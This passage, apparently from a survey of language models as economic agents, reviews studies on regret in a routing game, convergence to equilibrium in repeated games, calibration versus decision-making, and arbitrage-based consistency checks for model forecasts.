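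A second game added a free connecting road, which created a third route. Taking it is never worse for an individual, so in equilibrium all 18 travellers use it, and everyone then pays 360 instead of 300. Transport theorists know this as Braess's paradox. The average number of travellers on the new route was:

| What the history reports | Whole conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
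| Payoffs, own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

A standard version of exponential weights averaged 13.9 in the same game, and human subjects in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8. The same model does much worse or much better than either, depending on the format. Part of the improvement comes from outside the model, because when the format reports regrets, the costs of the other routes have already been calculated. Lower regret also made the group poorer in this game, since the agents closest to equilibrium paid 360.

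Summaries helped GPT-4o in the routing game but hurt GPT-4 on the alternating losses because the two kinds of summary differ. The routing game summary keeps the result of each round and drops the model's past messages. The summary Park and colleagues used keeps only totals, so it loses the order of events.

### Planning in repeated games

Regret tests hold the other players' moves fixed. Kang asks instead whether language models approach a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game, as the Bayesian players of Kalai and Lehrer do. He calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it meets two conditions:

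- It updates its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule.
- On the course that play actually takes, its strategy eventually becomes, and stays, almost a best reply to those beliefs.

Kang proves that if all players meet these conditions and their priors contain a grain of truth, then with probability 1 play eventually stays as close as desired to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. He excludes games like matching pennies.

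The second condition is weaker than in the classical theorem, which requires a best reply from the start. Kang weakens it because a language model draws its answers at random. He models such an agent as drawing one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and playing the best reply to that hypothesis. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss in payoff from relying on a single draw is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ.

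If the agent gives "grim trigger" a probability of 0.9 and "always defect" 0.1, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss disappears as the probability of one hypothesis approaches 1, or as the remaining hypotheses come to recommend the same reply. The argument assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy.

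Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other in five games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game, a price-promotion game, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who chooses the product's quality. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every round. Kang ran each setting 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

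He compared three procedures. The model chose directly with its reasoning switched off, or predicted the opponent's next move and then chose, or named the opponent's strategy from a list. In the third case, a simulation tried out several strategies against the named one, and the agent played the best. The percentages of play that matched each target were:

| Target | Choose directly | Predict, then choose | Name strategy, then simulate |
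|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100 in four games, 0 in the seller's game | 100 | 100 |
| A stated cooperative path | 0 | 0 | 99.5–100 |
| The same path, with payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10 | 0–15 | 73–79 |

The criterion in the first row is easy to meet, because it counts mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a success. The criterion in the second row is harder, but the prompt described the cooperative path and told the model to expect the other player to follow it. Kang therefore reads the result as a test of whether an agent can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs.

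On that reading, the third procedure succeeds, and it keeps most of its advantage when the agents have to learn their own payoffs. The experiments do not test the theorem's main assumption, because the list of strategies supplied the grain of truth, both players were the same model with the same list, and a simulation did the planning. They also do not show that a model deployed without this setup would reach cooperation, since the two simpler procedures hardly ever followed the cooperative path.

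The cooperating agents would also fail a regret test, since a no-regret learner almost never cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model with low regret in such a game may therefore simply have settled into mutual defection.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested a simpler requirement of consistent choice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with every payoff multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling does not change which choice has the highest expected payoff, so a player who maximises expected payoff would play the same way in all three versions.

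The models' willingness to cooperate changed with the stakes and when the same game was in Vietnamese instead of English. At times the language mattered as much as the choice of model. Anyone who picks the units or the language of a negotiation can therefore somewhat influence how such a model plays.

### Probabilities, and what the model does with them

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, for example to the letter B as the answer to a multiple-choice question. It can also write out a probability when asked how confident it is. Either of these probabilities can be calibrated without the other.

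OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's token probabilities with its accuracy on a set of exam questions, before and after post-training. The probabilities closely matched the rate of correct answers before post-training, and the match was much worse afterward. One would expect this if the rewards in post-training do not form a proper scoring rule.

Even perfect calibration protects an agent only if it acts on its probabilities. If a model correctly puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and still leaves the umbrella at home, a better forecast would not prevent the loss.

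*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates losses caused by wrong probabilities from losses caused by poor choices in three tasks, including weather forecasting and clinical decisions. It fine-tunes two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and then tests them. Training on stated probabilities improved the probabilities but did not always improve decisions. Training on decisions alone improved decisions, but by much less when the model had to state its probabilities before choosing.

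Stating a probability and making a choice thus seem to be partly separate abilities. Asking for the probability first helped the models choose better, though it could not correct a wrong probability. Training on both skills reduced both kinds of loss.

Kang cites similar evidence from Yamin and co-authors (2026), who found systematic mismatches between the probabilities that models state and the decisions they make. Such a model can have swap regret even if its forecasts are calibrated, because someone who used only its stated probabilities to make the best choice could earn more than the model does.

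### Pricing related questions

De Finetti's test can be run on a language model without waiting for any event to happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) does this with a system that generates forecasting questions, builds logically related versions of them, and collects the model's probability for each. The related sets include questions about an event and its opposite, or about an event, a second event given the first, and both together. The paper measures inconsistency as the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by trading against the model's answers.

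The logarithmic score gives one way to calculate an arbitrageur's profit from a model's inconsistent prices. The arbitrageur moves the model's price for an event from q to p and receives ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not. Suppose the model prices both rain and dry weather at 0.60, and the arbitrageur moves both prices to 0.50. The arbitrageur loses 0.182 on the event that happens and gains 0.223 on the other, for a sure profit of 0.041. If the model had priced both at 0.90, the profit would have been 1.02.

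The arbitrageur's profit is also the amount by which the corrected prices would have lowered the model's logarithmic loss, whatever the outcome. An inconsistent model's loss is therefore at least as large as that profit. Paleka and co-authors found that their consistency measures correlated with the models' Brier scores on questions whose answers were already known, which makes consistency a useful early signal of accuracy for forecasts about the distant future. They also released a set of questions that will resolve in 2028.

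Even if consistency and accuracy are correlated across models, one is not a substitute for the other, because a consistent forecaster can be very inaccurate. An arbitrageur can't profit from a forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.90 and dry weather 0.10. But if it rains on half the days, that forecaster's average logarithmic loss on the two questions is 2.41 a day, compared with 1.43 for an inconsistent model that gives both a probability of 0.60.

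The model doesn't learn during these tests. When it answers the two questions in separate conversations, it has no record of its first price when it gives the second, so it can't detect the conflict, and someone can profit from the same pair of questions again the next day.
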